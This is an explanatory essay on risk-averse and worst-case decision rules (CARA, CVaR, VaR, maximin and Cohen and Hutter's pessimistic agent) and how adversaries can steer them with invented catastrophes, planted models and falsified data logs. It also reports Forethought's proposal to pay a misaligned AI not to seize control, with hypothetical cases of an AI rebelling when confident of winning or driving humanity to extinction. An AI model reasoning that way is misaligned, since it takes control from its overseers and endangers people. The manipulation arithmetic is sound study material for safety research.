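# How adversaries can exploit risk-averse and worst-case agents

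## What is a risk-averse agent, and how can a rule built for safety be exploited?

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a program that steers a car. Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so an agent needs a rule for ranking its options. A risk-neutral agent multiplies each possible payoff of an action by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. A worst-case agent ranks actions by their worst possible outcome, or by the worst of the forecasts it takes seriously.

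Some AI researchers want to build cautious agents of these kinds because a machine that tries to avoid disaster seems safer than one that gambles. But someone who knows that an agent will give up a great deal to avoid a disaster can exploit this by threatening to cause one or trying to convince the agent that one is near. How well this works depends on the exact rule the agent follows, and cautious agents can follow quite different rules.

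### The rules, applied to one gamble

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with 90% probability, pays nothing with 9%, and loses $1,000 with 1%. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × $100 + 0.09 × $0 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $80. A risk-neutral agent would take the gamble over any sure payment below $80.

In expected utility theory, an agent uses a utility function u to convert each level of wealth w into a number, then maximises the expected value of u. If u is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as wealth grows, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the agent is risk-averse. The example that matters most for AI is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), where u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw) and a larger a means more caution. It is called "constant" because a CARA agent accepts and rejects the same bets whether it owns one dollar or a million. The function never rises above 1, but it has no lower bound.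 With a = 0.01 per dollar and a starting wealth of zero, winning $100 gives a utility of 0.63, while losing $1,000 gives about −22,000.

Utilities are hard to interpret, so economists convert them into money using the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For a CARA agent facing a random payoff X, it is −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)], where E stands for the expected value. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin flip for $100, which an agent with a = 0.01 values at about $38. The same agent values the gamble above at about −$540, so it would pay up to $540 to get out of a gamble that earns $80 on average. At a = 0.001 the value is about +$71, close to the risk-neutral figure. The agent starts refusing the gamble when a reaches about 0.0033, so whether it accepts depends on the value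 of a that the designer picks.

Finance developed measures of a distribution's tail, its rare and extreme outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) is the payoff at a chosen low quantile, such as the level that only 5% of outcomes fall below. (Banks usually count losses as positive numbers; here a lower number is worse.) Only 1% of the gamble's outcomes fall below zero, and the next 9% sit exactly at zero, so its VaR at 5% is 0. If the possible loss grew from a thousand dollars to a million, the VaR at 5% would still be 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that VaR can also make two portfolios held together look riskier than the sum of their separate risks, and that it is awkward to optimise.

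They favoured conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average payoff over the worst share α of outcomes. The worst 5% of the gamble consists of the 1% chance of −1,000 and four of the nine percentage points at 0, so the CVaR at 5% is (0.01 × −1,000 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = −200. A common shortcut, averaging everything at or below the VaR, would give −100, because it includes all nine points at 0 and so averages over the worst 10%. The shortcut is safe only for smooth distributions, which the 1999 paper assumed. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the measure to lumpy distributions, which matter in practice because many risk models use a finite list of scenarios.

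An agent that acts over many steps can apply CVaR either to its total payoff or afresh at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an example of a two-step process in which the average cost over the worst half of all runs is 3, but assuming the worse half of outcomes at each step gives a cost of 4, because the pessimism compounds. The drawback of applying CVaR to the total is that the agent may judge one action riskier than another at the start and reverse that judgment partway through.

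A maximin agent chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. It values the gamble at −1,000, and would do so even if the chance of the loss were one in a billion. Rigter objects that worst-case rules can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one.

Maxmin expected utility is a milder worst-case rule for ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probability distribution is right. The agent considers a set C of distributions and ranks each action f by its lowest expected utility under any of them: J(f) = min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler identified which preferences this formula describes. Their central condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two actions likes a random mixture of them at least as much. For example, if an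 urn holds red and black balls and the agent considers every proportion possible, it values a $100 bet on either colour at nothing. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50 (taking utility as equal to money).

In the running gamble, suppose the agent knows only that the chance of the $1,000 loss is between 0.5% and 3%, and that any increase in it lowers the chance of winning by the same amount. The worst case is 3%, where the expected value is 0.88 × $100 − 0.03 × $1,000 = $58, so the agent accepts. If the range went up to 10%, the worst-case expected value would be −$19, and the agent would refuse.

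| Rule | Value of the gamble | Accepts it over doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 80 | Yes |
| CARA, a = 0.001 | about 71 | Yes |
| Maxmin expected payoff, chance of loss up to 3% | 58 | Yes |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | Indifferent |
| Maxmin expected payoff, chance of loss up to 10% | −19 | No |
| CVaR at 5% | −200 | No |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | about −540 | No |
| Maximin | −1,000 | No |

The best-known attempt to turn the maxmin idea into a design for a general AI is the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience which actions bring reward. It holds many models of how the world works, each with a weight that it updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the models in order of weight, starting with the highest, until their combined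 weight exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst model in that group. Suppose three models have weights of 80%, 17% and 3%. At β = 0.95 the agent plans with the first two and ignores the third. At β = 0.98 it includes the third, and if that model forecasts ruin, the forecast counts as much as any other, because the weights only determine which models are included.

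Within each model, though, the agent judges an action by its average payoff. An agent using maxmin expected utility does the same if its utility is money. Such an agent distrusts its probabilities but is risk-neutral when it is sure of the odds, whereas a CARA or CVaR agent gives bad outcomes extra weight even when it knows the odds exactly.

### The opponent inside CVaR

CVaR nevertheless has a second definition, called the dual form, that makes it a worst-case rule as well. In this definition, a hypothetical opponent can multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor between 0 and 1/α before the agent plays the gamble, provided that the new probabilities still add up to one. The CVaR is the lowest expected payoff the opponent can produce. In the notation of *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025), it is the minimum of E[ξZ]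 subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1, where Z is the payoff and ξ is the multiplying factor.

For α = 5% the cap is 20. The opponent first raises the chance of the $1,000 loss from 1% to 20%. He then raises the chance of the next-worst outcome, zero, from 9% to 80%, which is well within the cap and leaves no chance of a win. The expected payoff is 0.2 × −1,000 + 0.8 × 0 = −200, as before. The smaller α is, the stronger the opponent the agent imagines. At α = 100% the cap is 1, so the opponent can change nothing and CVaR equals the expected payoff of 80. At α = 1% he can make the loss certain, and CVaR coincides with maximin at −1,000.

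Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the idea to sequential decisions. They showed that an agent minimising the CVaR of its costs also minimises expected cost under the worst errors in its model of the world, within a fixed error budget. An engineer can therefore use the same objective to protect against bad luck or a faulty simulator.

Because the cap multiplies probabilities, an outcome to which the agent gives probability zero stays at zero. The imagined opponent can therefore exaggerate dangers the agent already considers possible but cannot add new ones, though a real opponent may be able to.

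### Why build cautious agents

Engineers build risk-averse agents partly for practical reasons. A robot trained in simulation meets slightly different physics in the real world, and a small mismatch can ruin its performance. Foffano and colleagues train against this by generating simulated runs that go badly for the agent. In effect, the opponent in the dual form generates the training data. On standard simulated-robot tasks with altered physics, their agent outperformed existing robust methods. Rigter gives the example of a medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. Doctors may reasonably prefer a gentler treatment with a slightly worse average outcome.

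Cohen and Hutter have the more ambitious aim of designing an AI that avoids catastrophes its designers never thought to describe. Their main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before (with a technical limit on how hard E is to recognise). Consider a model that matches the true world until E occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. While the agent plans with this model, it expects no reward from any policy that brings E about, so it does something else or, if every option looks worthless, hands the decision to a human mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time on its own is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial weight on this model. If that weight was 1%, β = 0.9999 keeps the risk to at most 1%. In the long run the agent also does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the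 construction is an idealisation that nobody could run on a realistic set of models.

The current proposal has a different rationale. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, starts from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers never intended. If this AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything and is risk-neutral in resources, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. If it instead has CARA utility with a = 0.01, and thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will keep a promise to pay it, it prefers to cooperate once the promised sum reaches about $394, or roughly ten cents a day at a 10% annual discount rate. Its utility cannot exceed 1, so it values the universe barely more than a few hundred dollars and prefers whichever it is more likely to get.

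By the same arithmetic, an outsider cannot outbid the developers if the AI gives the outsider's promises at most a 50% chance of being kept, because no bribe can then beat the $394. This is the proposal's best reason for thinking a cautious AI would be harder to corrupt than a bold one, but it depends on the AI continuing to trust its developers more than it trusts strangers.

Even a risk-averse AI would rebel if it were nearly certain of winning, because it would trust no promise more than its own chance of success. An AI that is far too risk-averse would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating. Forethought prefers CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly because trainers can reward it accurately without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is. Dhoot and colleagues have begun to train language models from the Qwen and Gemma families to be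 risk-averse, using a written description of a risk-averse character. The models became substantially more risk-averse, although one was too cautious on every test question near the intended point of indifference.

### If the agent already expects the worst, what can an adversary add?

Here, an adversary exploits an agent when it uses knowledge of how the agent's decision rule responds to gain at the agent's expense. This definition excludes losses that come from caution alone. An agent that turns down the running gamble forgoes $80 on average, but it has not been exploited if nobody arranged the refusal or profits from it.

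The definition also covers more than money pumps, the traps that decision theorists usually study. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent welcomes, that leaves it poorer for certain. Forethought points out that CARA agents are immune to the usual money pumps because they maximise expected utility, but they can still be exploited. The CARA agent that would pay $540 to be rid of the gamble is consistent. The gamble is worth $80 on average, so a dealer who had rivals and didn't know the agent's rule would have to offer money for it. A dealer who knows the rule and has no rivals can instead charge the agent nearly $540 to take the gamble away, gaining about $620 in expectation.

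A defender of worst-case agents could reply that these agents already plan as though an enemy were choosing the outcome, so a real adversary should not surprise them. Cohen and Hutter remark that their agent looks as if it believes in an adversary.

Game theory makes this reply precise. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let U(s, t) be the agent's payoff when it plays strategy s and the opponent plays t. The worst-case payoff of s is the minimum of U(s, t) over all t. Let v be the highest worst-case payoff of any strategy, and let s* be a strategy that reaches it. Then U(s*, t) is at least v for every t, so no opponent can push the agent below v. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite zero-sum games where players may randomise, a good enough opponent can also hold the agent down to v, so no other strategy could guarantee more.

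The agent can even announce its strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the faces match but loses a dollar if they differ. A player who chooses a face by tossing the coin breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows about the tossing. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Rigter describes, builds on this logic. Engineers train an agent and an adversary together as opponents in a zero-sum game, and the agent learns to cope with the worst disturbances the adversary can find.

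The guarantee is sound, but it depends on conditions that real adversaries need not respect.

**The adversary may shape what the agent believes possible.** The value v is a minimum over a list of possibilities, and the guarantee applies only relative to that list. Suppose the earlier agent with a range of probabilities is considering a business venture that a rival also wants. The true chance of loss is 1%, but the agent's range goes up to 3%, so it values the venture at $58 and plans to invest. The rival then circulates an alarming study that raises the top of the range to 10%. The agent's value for the venture falls to −$19, so it withdraws, and the rival takes a venture worth $80 on average. The agent never received less than its rule guaranteed, but the rival had lowered the amount guaranteed.

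In Cohen and Hutter's design, the list of models depends on everything the agent has observed, so anyone who can influence the observations has some influence over the list. The safety proof also shows that a false alarm could persist. The ruin model makes the same predictions as the truth until E happens, so no evidence can count against it before then, and the proof works just as well if E is harmless. The agent might therefore avoid a harmless action indefinitely, unless a mentor refutes the model by doing E once with no ill effect. An adversary can also keep a real danger off the list. The agent's calculation then leaves out the true world, and the guarantee no longer applies.

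**The game may not be zero-sum.** Most opponents want something for themselves and have no interest in harming the agent for its own sake. Suppose two negotiators can each insist or give way. If both give way, they get 3 each. If only one insists, that one gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, the talks collapse and each loses 10. A maximin agent compares the worst result of insisting, −10, with the worst result of giving way, 1, and gives way. (Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of insisting lowers its worst-case expected payoff.) The other side then gets 5 by insisting, and the agent gets 1.

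Here both sides would lose 10 in a collapse, but the maximin agent acts as though its opponent might want one. That would make sense if the agent's loss were the opponent's gain. Because the maximin rule doesn't take the opponent's payoffs into account, the agent can't exploit the opponent's fear of a collapse, while the opponent can exploit the agent's. Threats rely on the same imbalance, though whether a CARA agent gives in to one depends on further details.

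**The adversary may know the agent's response in advance.** This knowledge doesn't help the adversary in matching pennies, but it decides the outcome of the negotiation. Let q be the opponent's probability that the agent will give way. The opponent's expected payoff is 5q − 10(1 − q) from insisting and 3q + (1 − q) from giving way, so insisting is better only if q is above 11/13, or about 85%. If q is lower, the opponent does better to give way, and a maximin agent gets 3. An opponent who has learned that the agent follows maximin puts q at 100% and insists, which cuts the agent's payoff from 3 to 1 and raises the opponent's from 3 to 5.

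If the rival in the earlier example knows the rule, it can also work out how much alarm to spread. The venture's value is 91 − 1,100p, where p is the top of the agent's range, so the rival only has to push p just past 8.3%. For an agent that uses a single probability, the corresponding figure is its critical credence, the lowest probability of disaster at which it changes its action.

An adversary may get such knowledge easily. Forethought suggests that AI companies should write risk aversion into their model specs, which describe how a company wants its models to behave, and some companies publish theirs. Even without a published spec, anyone with access to one copy of a model can test offers, warnings and bluffs on it, then take whatever worked to another copy.

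## How little evidence of a catastrophe is enough to steer a cautious agent?

Suppose an agent is running a task that earns $10 if it continues and nothing if it stops. An adversary who wants the task stopped invents a $1,000 disaster and warns the agent that continuing may cause it. The agent can't be certain the warning is false, so it gives the disaster some probability p. Continuing then pays g = $10 with probability 1 − p and loses L = $1,000 with probability p, while stopping always pays $0. The critical credence is the p at which the agent is indifferent between continuing and stopping. An agent that thinks one such warning in a thousand is true has p = 0.1%, and whether it stops depends only on its decision rule.

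### The critical credence of each rule

A risk-neutral agent is indifferent when (1 − p)g − pL = 0, so p = g/(g + L) = 10/1,010, or 0.99%. It carries on unless it thinks at least one in 101 such warnings is true.

CVaR at level α is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. When p is below α, that share includes every disaster, and ordinary outcomes make up the rest, so the average is [−pL + (α − p)g]/α. Setting it to zero gives p = αg/(g + L), which at α = 5% is 0.05%, or about one warning in 2,020. This is the risk-neutral figure multiplied by α, because the opponent in the dual form can multiply the chance of disaster by 20, so the agent treats a credence of 0.05% as though it were 0.99%.

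The VaR at 5% of continuing is +10 when p is below 5% and −L when p is above 5%. The critical credence is therefore α and does not depend on L.

A CARA agent is indifferent when the expected value of e^(−aX) equals 1, where X is the payoff from continuing. Solving for p gives

p = (1 − e^(−ag)) / (e^(aL) − e^(−ag)).

With a = 0.01 the numerator is 0.095 and the denominator about 22,026, so p is about 0.0004%, or one warning in 231,000.

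A maximin agent stops as soon as it considers the story possible, because the worst outcome of continuing is then −1,000 and the worst outcome of stopping is 0. An agent using maxmin expected utility (with utility equal to money) stops when the highest probability in its range for the story exceeds 0.99%, even if the rest of the range is far lower.

CARA and maximin differ in whether any chance of catastrophe is small enough to accept, even though the gap between them looks small here. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses experiments from 1998 and 2009 that offered people a reward for swallowing one pill from a stack containing a deadly one. Under expected utility, a large enough stack makes the deal acceptable to anyone, however risk-averse. The paper reports that some subjects refused whatever the size of the stack, as a maximin agent would.

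An adversary can steer any of these agents without convincing it that the warning is true. A CARA agent that is 99.999% sure the warning is false will still stop, and its 0.001% credence may be reasonable for a claim it can't check. Getting better at judging who is lying therefore helps it less than one might expect, unless the improvement is enormous.

### Bigger lies and more believable lies

An adversary can also calculate how large a loss to invent from the probability it expects the agent to give the story. If that probability is 0.1%, the invented loss must reach g(1 − p)/p = $9,990 to move a risk-neutral agent, but only αg/p − g = $490 to move the CVaR agent and about $457 to move the CARA agent.

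| Rule | Critical credence, L = 1,000 | Critical credence, L = 10,000 | Loss needed at a credence of 0.1% | Loss needed at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.99% | 0.1% | 9,990 | about 10 million |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 490 | about 500,000 |
| VaR at 5% | 5% | 5% | no loss is enough | no loss is enough |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 0.0004% | under 10^−42 % | about 457 | about 1,146 |
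| Maximin | any | any | any | any |

An adversary can't sway a value-at-risk (VaR) agent by exaggerating the size of a catastrophe that the agent gives less than a 5% chance. The adversary has to raise that probability above 5%. With a maximin agent, the adversary only has to get the agent to treat the catastrophe as possible. After that, its probability doesn't matter, and its size matters only if the alternative also has a bad worst case.

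The risk-neutral and CVaR agents respond to both the size of the claimed loss and the credence they give it. For large losses, a claim ten times bigger needs about a tenth of the credence to steer them. The CARA agent is far more sensitive to size, and each extra $230 of claimed loss cuts its critical credence by a factor of ten. For losses below about $450, though, the CVaR agent is easier to steer than the CARA agent. At $100, the CARA agent's critical credence is 5.2%, not far below the risk-neutral agent's 9.1%, while the CVaR agent's is 0.45%. A test that used only small invented losses would therefore make the CARA agent look robust.

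Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes an absurdly large claim and asks for something small. The usual victim is risk-neutral. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines a paperclip-maximising AI that meets someone who claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips. A credence of 10^−12 could be enough to make the AI hand over a little of its resources. At that credence in the stop-or-continue example, an adversary would have to invent a loss of about $10 trillion to stop the risk-neutral agent, but a loss of only $2,528 to stop the CARA agent.

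The natural reply is that larger claims deserve less belief. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Pascal tells the mugger that he thinks a promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to be kept than a smaller one, partly because he doubts the mugger has that much money. This reply works for a risk-neutral agent if its credence falls faster than the claimed loss grows, because beyond some point a bigger lie then has less effect on the agent.

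For a CARA agent, the discount would have to be far steeper. Raising the claim from $1,000 to $2,000 lowers the critical credence by a factor of about 22,000, so the larger claim steers the agent more easily unless the agent finds it at least 22,000 times less believable. It's hard to think of ordinary evidence that would justify such a steep discount, since plenty of real accidents cost $2,000.

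A CARA agent resists promises much better than threats. Suppose the mugger asks for $10 and offers a fortune in return. Because CARA utility never rises above 1, the agent refuses unless it thinks the chance of payment is at least 9.5%, however large the fortune. A designer who tested the agent only with extravagant promises would wrongly conclude that it was immune to Pascal's mugging, because the tests would miss its vulnerability to threats.

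The cap on utility also limits how far larger benefits can persuade the agent to continue. If the $10 gain became arbitrarily large, the critical credence for a $1,000 loss would rise only to e^(−10), or about 0.0045%. Forethought gives a more extreme example of an AI with a = 0.01 that values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An honest adviser who wants such an agent to continue has to dispute the story of the catastrophe, because pointing to the benefits won't be enough.

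### A floor under the losses

All the CARA figures so far rest on the assumption that the agent could lose the claimed amount. In Forethought's main example, an AI whose rebellion fails ends up with $0, the worst outcome it can face. If the AI cares only about its own wealth and can't go into debt, an invented loss larger than its wealth has no more effect than an invented loss of everything it has.

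Suppose an AI's only wealth is the promised $394 from the earlier example. It can lose at most $394, and substituting that for L gives a critical credence of 0.19%. A story about losing $1,000 or a billion dollars is no more effective than one about losing the $394. The floor raises the credence the adversary needs by a factor of more than 400.

This protection shrinks quickly as the agent gets richer. Forethought advises companies to pay tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, to leave a margin for error about how risk-averse the AI is and how far it trusts them. At ten times the minimum, the AI has $3,940 to lose, and its critical credence for a claim that it will lose all of it is around one in 10^18. CARA agents don't take more risks as they get richer, which Forethought counts as an advantage, but they do have more to lose. A smaller a would help. Forethought calculates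 that an AI with a = 0.000001 could still be paid not to rebel, for about $3.94 million. Such an agent treats a claimed loss of $1,000 almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent does, and its response rises steeply with the size of the claimed loss only once that loss runs into millions.

A deeper reason to put a floor under utility is that expected utility may otherwise be undefined. Suppose an agent gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express, with less for hypotheses that need longer programs. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved that under a prior of this kind, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values only if it is bounded. His follow-up, *Convergence of Expected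 Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extended the problem to agents choosing between policies and suggested that bounding utility is perhaps the simplest solution. CARA utility is bounded above but not below, so it meets only half of this condition unless something limits the losses.

Whether there is a floor depends on what the AI ultimately values. The paperclip example has none because the number of red paperclips has no obvious limit, and the same is true of an AI that cares about human suffering. Forethought accepts that such an AI might disobey instructions over tiny risks of catastrophe, but argues that payment would often keep it obedient. The AI can spend its wages on making a catastrophe less severe, which under CARA is almost as valuable as preventing it. If the AI is more than 50% confident that it will receive and spend its pay if the catastrophe happens, it will follow an instruction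 that roughly doubles the risk. At 90% confidence, it will tolerate about a tenfold increase.

An adversary can get around this by choosing a disaster that the AI thinks is almost impossible. If the AI puts the background risk at one in a billion, a story that raises it to one in a million multiplies it by a thousand. By Forethought's figures, the AI would then obey only if it were more than 99.9% confident of being paid.

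### How an invented model gets into the pessimistic agent's set

Defenders of maximin usually limit which scenarios count. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein (2024) discusses in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, would apply the rule only to outcomes that are in some sense realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. The filter is in effect a critical credence, so whoever sets it also determines how believable an adversary's lie must be to influence the agent.

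The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter has an explicit filter. It consults models in descending order of weight and stops once their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. Suppose it has only two models, the true one and an invented one with a smaller weight w, in which continuing is certain to cause the disaster. The agent consults the true model first and stops there if that model's weight, 1 − w, exceeds β. It also consults the invented model when w is above 1 − β, which is 5% at β = 0.95 and 0.01% at β = 0.9999. Raising L doesn't change whether the agent consults the invented model.

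At β = 0.95 the agent therefore stops only at 5% credence in certain ruin, while a risk-neutral agent stops at 0.99%. But a hedged, responsible-sounding warning is more dangerous for this design than a prediction of certain ruin. The pessimistic agent averages over outcomes within each model, so a model that gives the disaster a 1% chance is bad enough to stop it. The adversary needs 5% credence in the claim that there is a 1% risk, which is much easier to obtain than 5% credence in the stronger claim. Multiplying the two thresholds gives an overall probability of (1 − β) × g/(g + L), or 0.05%, which is exactly the critical credence of the CVaR agent with α = 1 − β.

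With more than two models, an invented model can pass the filter with even less weight. Suppose the true model has a weight of 90%, the invented one 1%, and 900 others 0.01% each. At β = 0.95, the true model falls short of the threshold by itself, so the agent adds the next heaviest, which is the invented one. It passes with a weight of 1%, although the two-model case suggested it would need 5%. Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many models, so we should expect many with very small weights.

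Learning doesn't necessarily eliminate an invented model. If the model differs from the true one only in predicting ruin after an event that has never happened, the ratio of their weights stays constant. If they begin at 0.3% and 30%, and experience eliminates all their rivals, they end at about 1% and 99%, so the invented model's weight more than triples without any evidence in its favour.

The designer could lower β to exclude such models, but that would weaken the safety theorem, which relies on models of the same kind to predict real catastrophes.

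### Making inaction the disaster

An adversary can use these methods to make a cautious agent act as well as stop, because nothing in the rules favours inaction. In Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger tells Pascal that humanity will perish within years unless he does as he is told, and insists that this is only a friendly warning.

Suppose the adversary wants the agent to do something that costs it $10, such as making a payment, and says that refusing may bring on the $1,000 disaster. A risk-neutral agent complies when p × 1,000 exceeds 10, so its critical credence is 1%. The critical credence is 0.05% for CVaR at 5%, 5% for VaR, and about 0.0005% for CARA. A maximin agent complies if it considers the disaster possible at all. These thresholds are almost the same as before. Forethought describes an extreme case that needs no adversary, in which a risk-averse AI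 devoted to human welfare tries to drive humanity extinct to guard against small risks of a worse fate.

Real choices often involve frightening stories about both options. Let q be the credence that stopping causes a $1,000 loss, and p the credence that continuing does. The risk-neutral agent continues as long as p exceeds q by less than about one percentage point. The CVaR agent allows a gap of about 0.05 points (if both credences are below 5%), and the CARA agent allows about 0.0004 points. Equally believable stories cancel out, so a defender could in principle counter a scare by pointing to a similar danger from the other option.

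The cancellation has to be very precise when the stakes are large. If both disasters cost a billion dollars, any difference between p and q of more than one in 100 million outweighs the $10 for a risk-neutral agent. Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), made this point about an AI that calculates every probability, however small. Unless the probabilities cancelled exactly, the differences between them would dominate its choice. The same thing happens to a cautious agent at far smaller stakes.

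Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein compares an option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5 to one with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first, even if nobody cares about the difference between −5 and −6. An adversary can exploit this by always naming a slightly larger disaster than the other side has named. It can also name more disasters. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it pays to eliminate even one of them, it may have nothing left for ordinary hazards that have a 90% chance of happening.

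A maximin agent ignores possible benefits, however large, so they cannot offset a possible catastrophe. Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) described "miracles", uncertain chances of extraordinarily large benefits, as a possible mirror image of worst cases. An invented miracle would sway a risk-neutral agent as much as an invented catastrophe of the same size and probability.

Cohen and Hutter's agent handles this kind of contest best, because rewards in their setting can't fall below zero. Once both options have a worst-case value of zero, nobody can make either look worse, and the agent defers to its mentor. This also protects it against threats meant to push it into unprecedented actions. If β is high enough, its set of models already includes one in which the new action brings ruin, so claims about the dangers of inaction can at most produce a tie, which sends the decision to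 the mentor. The protection doesn't extend to familiar actions. If the mentor has made payments before, the set isn't guaranteed to include a model in which another payment brings ruin, and the adversary can steer the agent into paying.

### Can evidence limit the worst case?

Researchers who work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't model their whole environment, would object that much of this criticism applies to a crude version of worst-case reasoning. Their agent applies maximin within each hypothesis, but a hypothesis can be a partial description of the world, such as "the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%", which leaves everything else open. The agent puts ordinary probabilities on the hypotheses, updates them on evidence, and assumes the worst only about things it has no way to learn.

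Suppose the agent in the stop-or-continue example gives weight z to the hypothesis that anything might happen if it continues, and the rest to the hypothesis that the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%. The worst case for continuing is −$1,000 under the first hypothesis and 10 − 1,010 × 0.001 = $8.99 under the second. The agent continues if −1,000z + 8.99(1 − z) is positive, which requires z to be below 0.89%. A plain maximin agent would stop at any z above zero, while this one behaves almost like the risk-neutral agent. It also ignores stories in which the disaster happens whatever it does, because they lower the value of both options equally, so an adversary has to tie the disaster to the agent's choice.

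The agent still needs evidence to set an upper limit on the chance of disaster. If it has continued safely about 300 times under the same conditions, it can be fairly confident that the chance is below 1% each time, since a 1% chance would produce at least one disaster in 95% of such series. That limit is roughly low enough to answer a claim that continuing risks a $1,000 loss. A claimed loss of a million dollars calls for a limit near 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 safe steps to establish. The adversary can make the claimed loss a thousand times larger much faster than the agent can gather the evidence to answer it. The adversary can also claim that the next step differs from all the previous ones, in which case the safe record may be useless.

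The problem is worse if the adversary supplies the evidence. Consider a simplified agent that gives 99.9% weight to the hypothesis that the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%, and 0.1% weight to the hypothesis that it could be as high as 10%. If we use the upper limit for each hypothesis, continuing is worth about $8.89 to the agent. The adversary then forges a single report that the task has caused a disaster elsewhere. The report is 100 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the weight on that hypothesis rises to about 9%. Continuing is now worth about −$0.11, and the agent stops. One more safe run would be enough to make it continue, but it can't observe one because it has stopped.

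The agent does much better if it allows for forgery. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance of seeing a forged report whether or not the task is dangerous. The report is then less than three times as likely under the second hypothesis, so its weight rises only from 0.1% to about 0.28%, and the agent carries on. The infra-Bayesian reply therefore works fairly well against an adversary the agent has reason to suspect, but less well against one who can corrupt the sensors or training data the agent uses to decide whom to suspect.

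## Can corrupted data or sensor readings create false danger?

An agent usually has to trust its own records, even when it can doubt a stranger's warning. Suppose the agent from the stop-or-continue example judges its task by a log of 10,000 past runs, each of which earned $10. An adversary who wants the task stopped replaces 100 of the entries with false losses. Statisticians call this contamination, and here the contaminated share ε is 1%.

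A risk-neutral agent averages the whole log, so it stops only if each false loss exceeds $990. An agent using CVaR at 5% averages the worst 500 entries, which are the 100 false ones and 400 honest ones, so its average drops below zero once each false loss exceeds $40. The CARA agent with a = 0.01 stops once each false loss exceeds about $234, and a maximin agent stops after a single false entry showing any loss. The VaR agent doesn't react until the adversary has falsified about 5% of the log.

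These figures come from the same formulas as the critical credences, with the frequency of losses in the log replacing the agent's belief. Smaller false losses are harder to detect, since an auditor would probably query a hundred losses of $990 but could mistake losses of $40 for ordinary bad days.

### Why the tail magnifies bad data

Suppose an agent considers only the worst share α of its data, and an adversary falsifies a share ε of the entries. If the false entries are worse than nearly all the honest ones, they all fall within that worst share and make up ε/α of it. With ε = 1%, false entries make up 20% of the data the agent considers when α = 5%, and all of it when α = 1%.

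Replacing a share ε of $10 gains with losses of L lowers the average by ε(10 + L) but lowers the CVaR by (ε/α)(10 + L). In CVaR's dual form, an imaginary opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. This extra weight applies to false entries as well as true ones, so the mechanism that protects the agent from real dangers also makes it overreact to false ones.

CVaR is fragile even when nobody tampers with the data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that choose the option with the lowest CVaR of losses in a sample, using heavy-tailed data, in which extreme losses are common enough that the variance may be infinite. The paper gives a bound on the learner's error that is proportional to 1/α and proves that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. If the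 variance is finite, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a learner using α = 5% needs about 400 times as many examples as one using the plain average to get the same bound.

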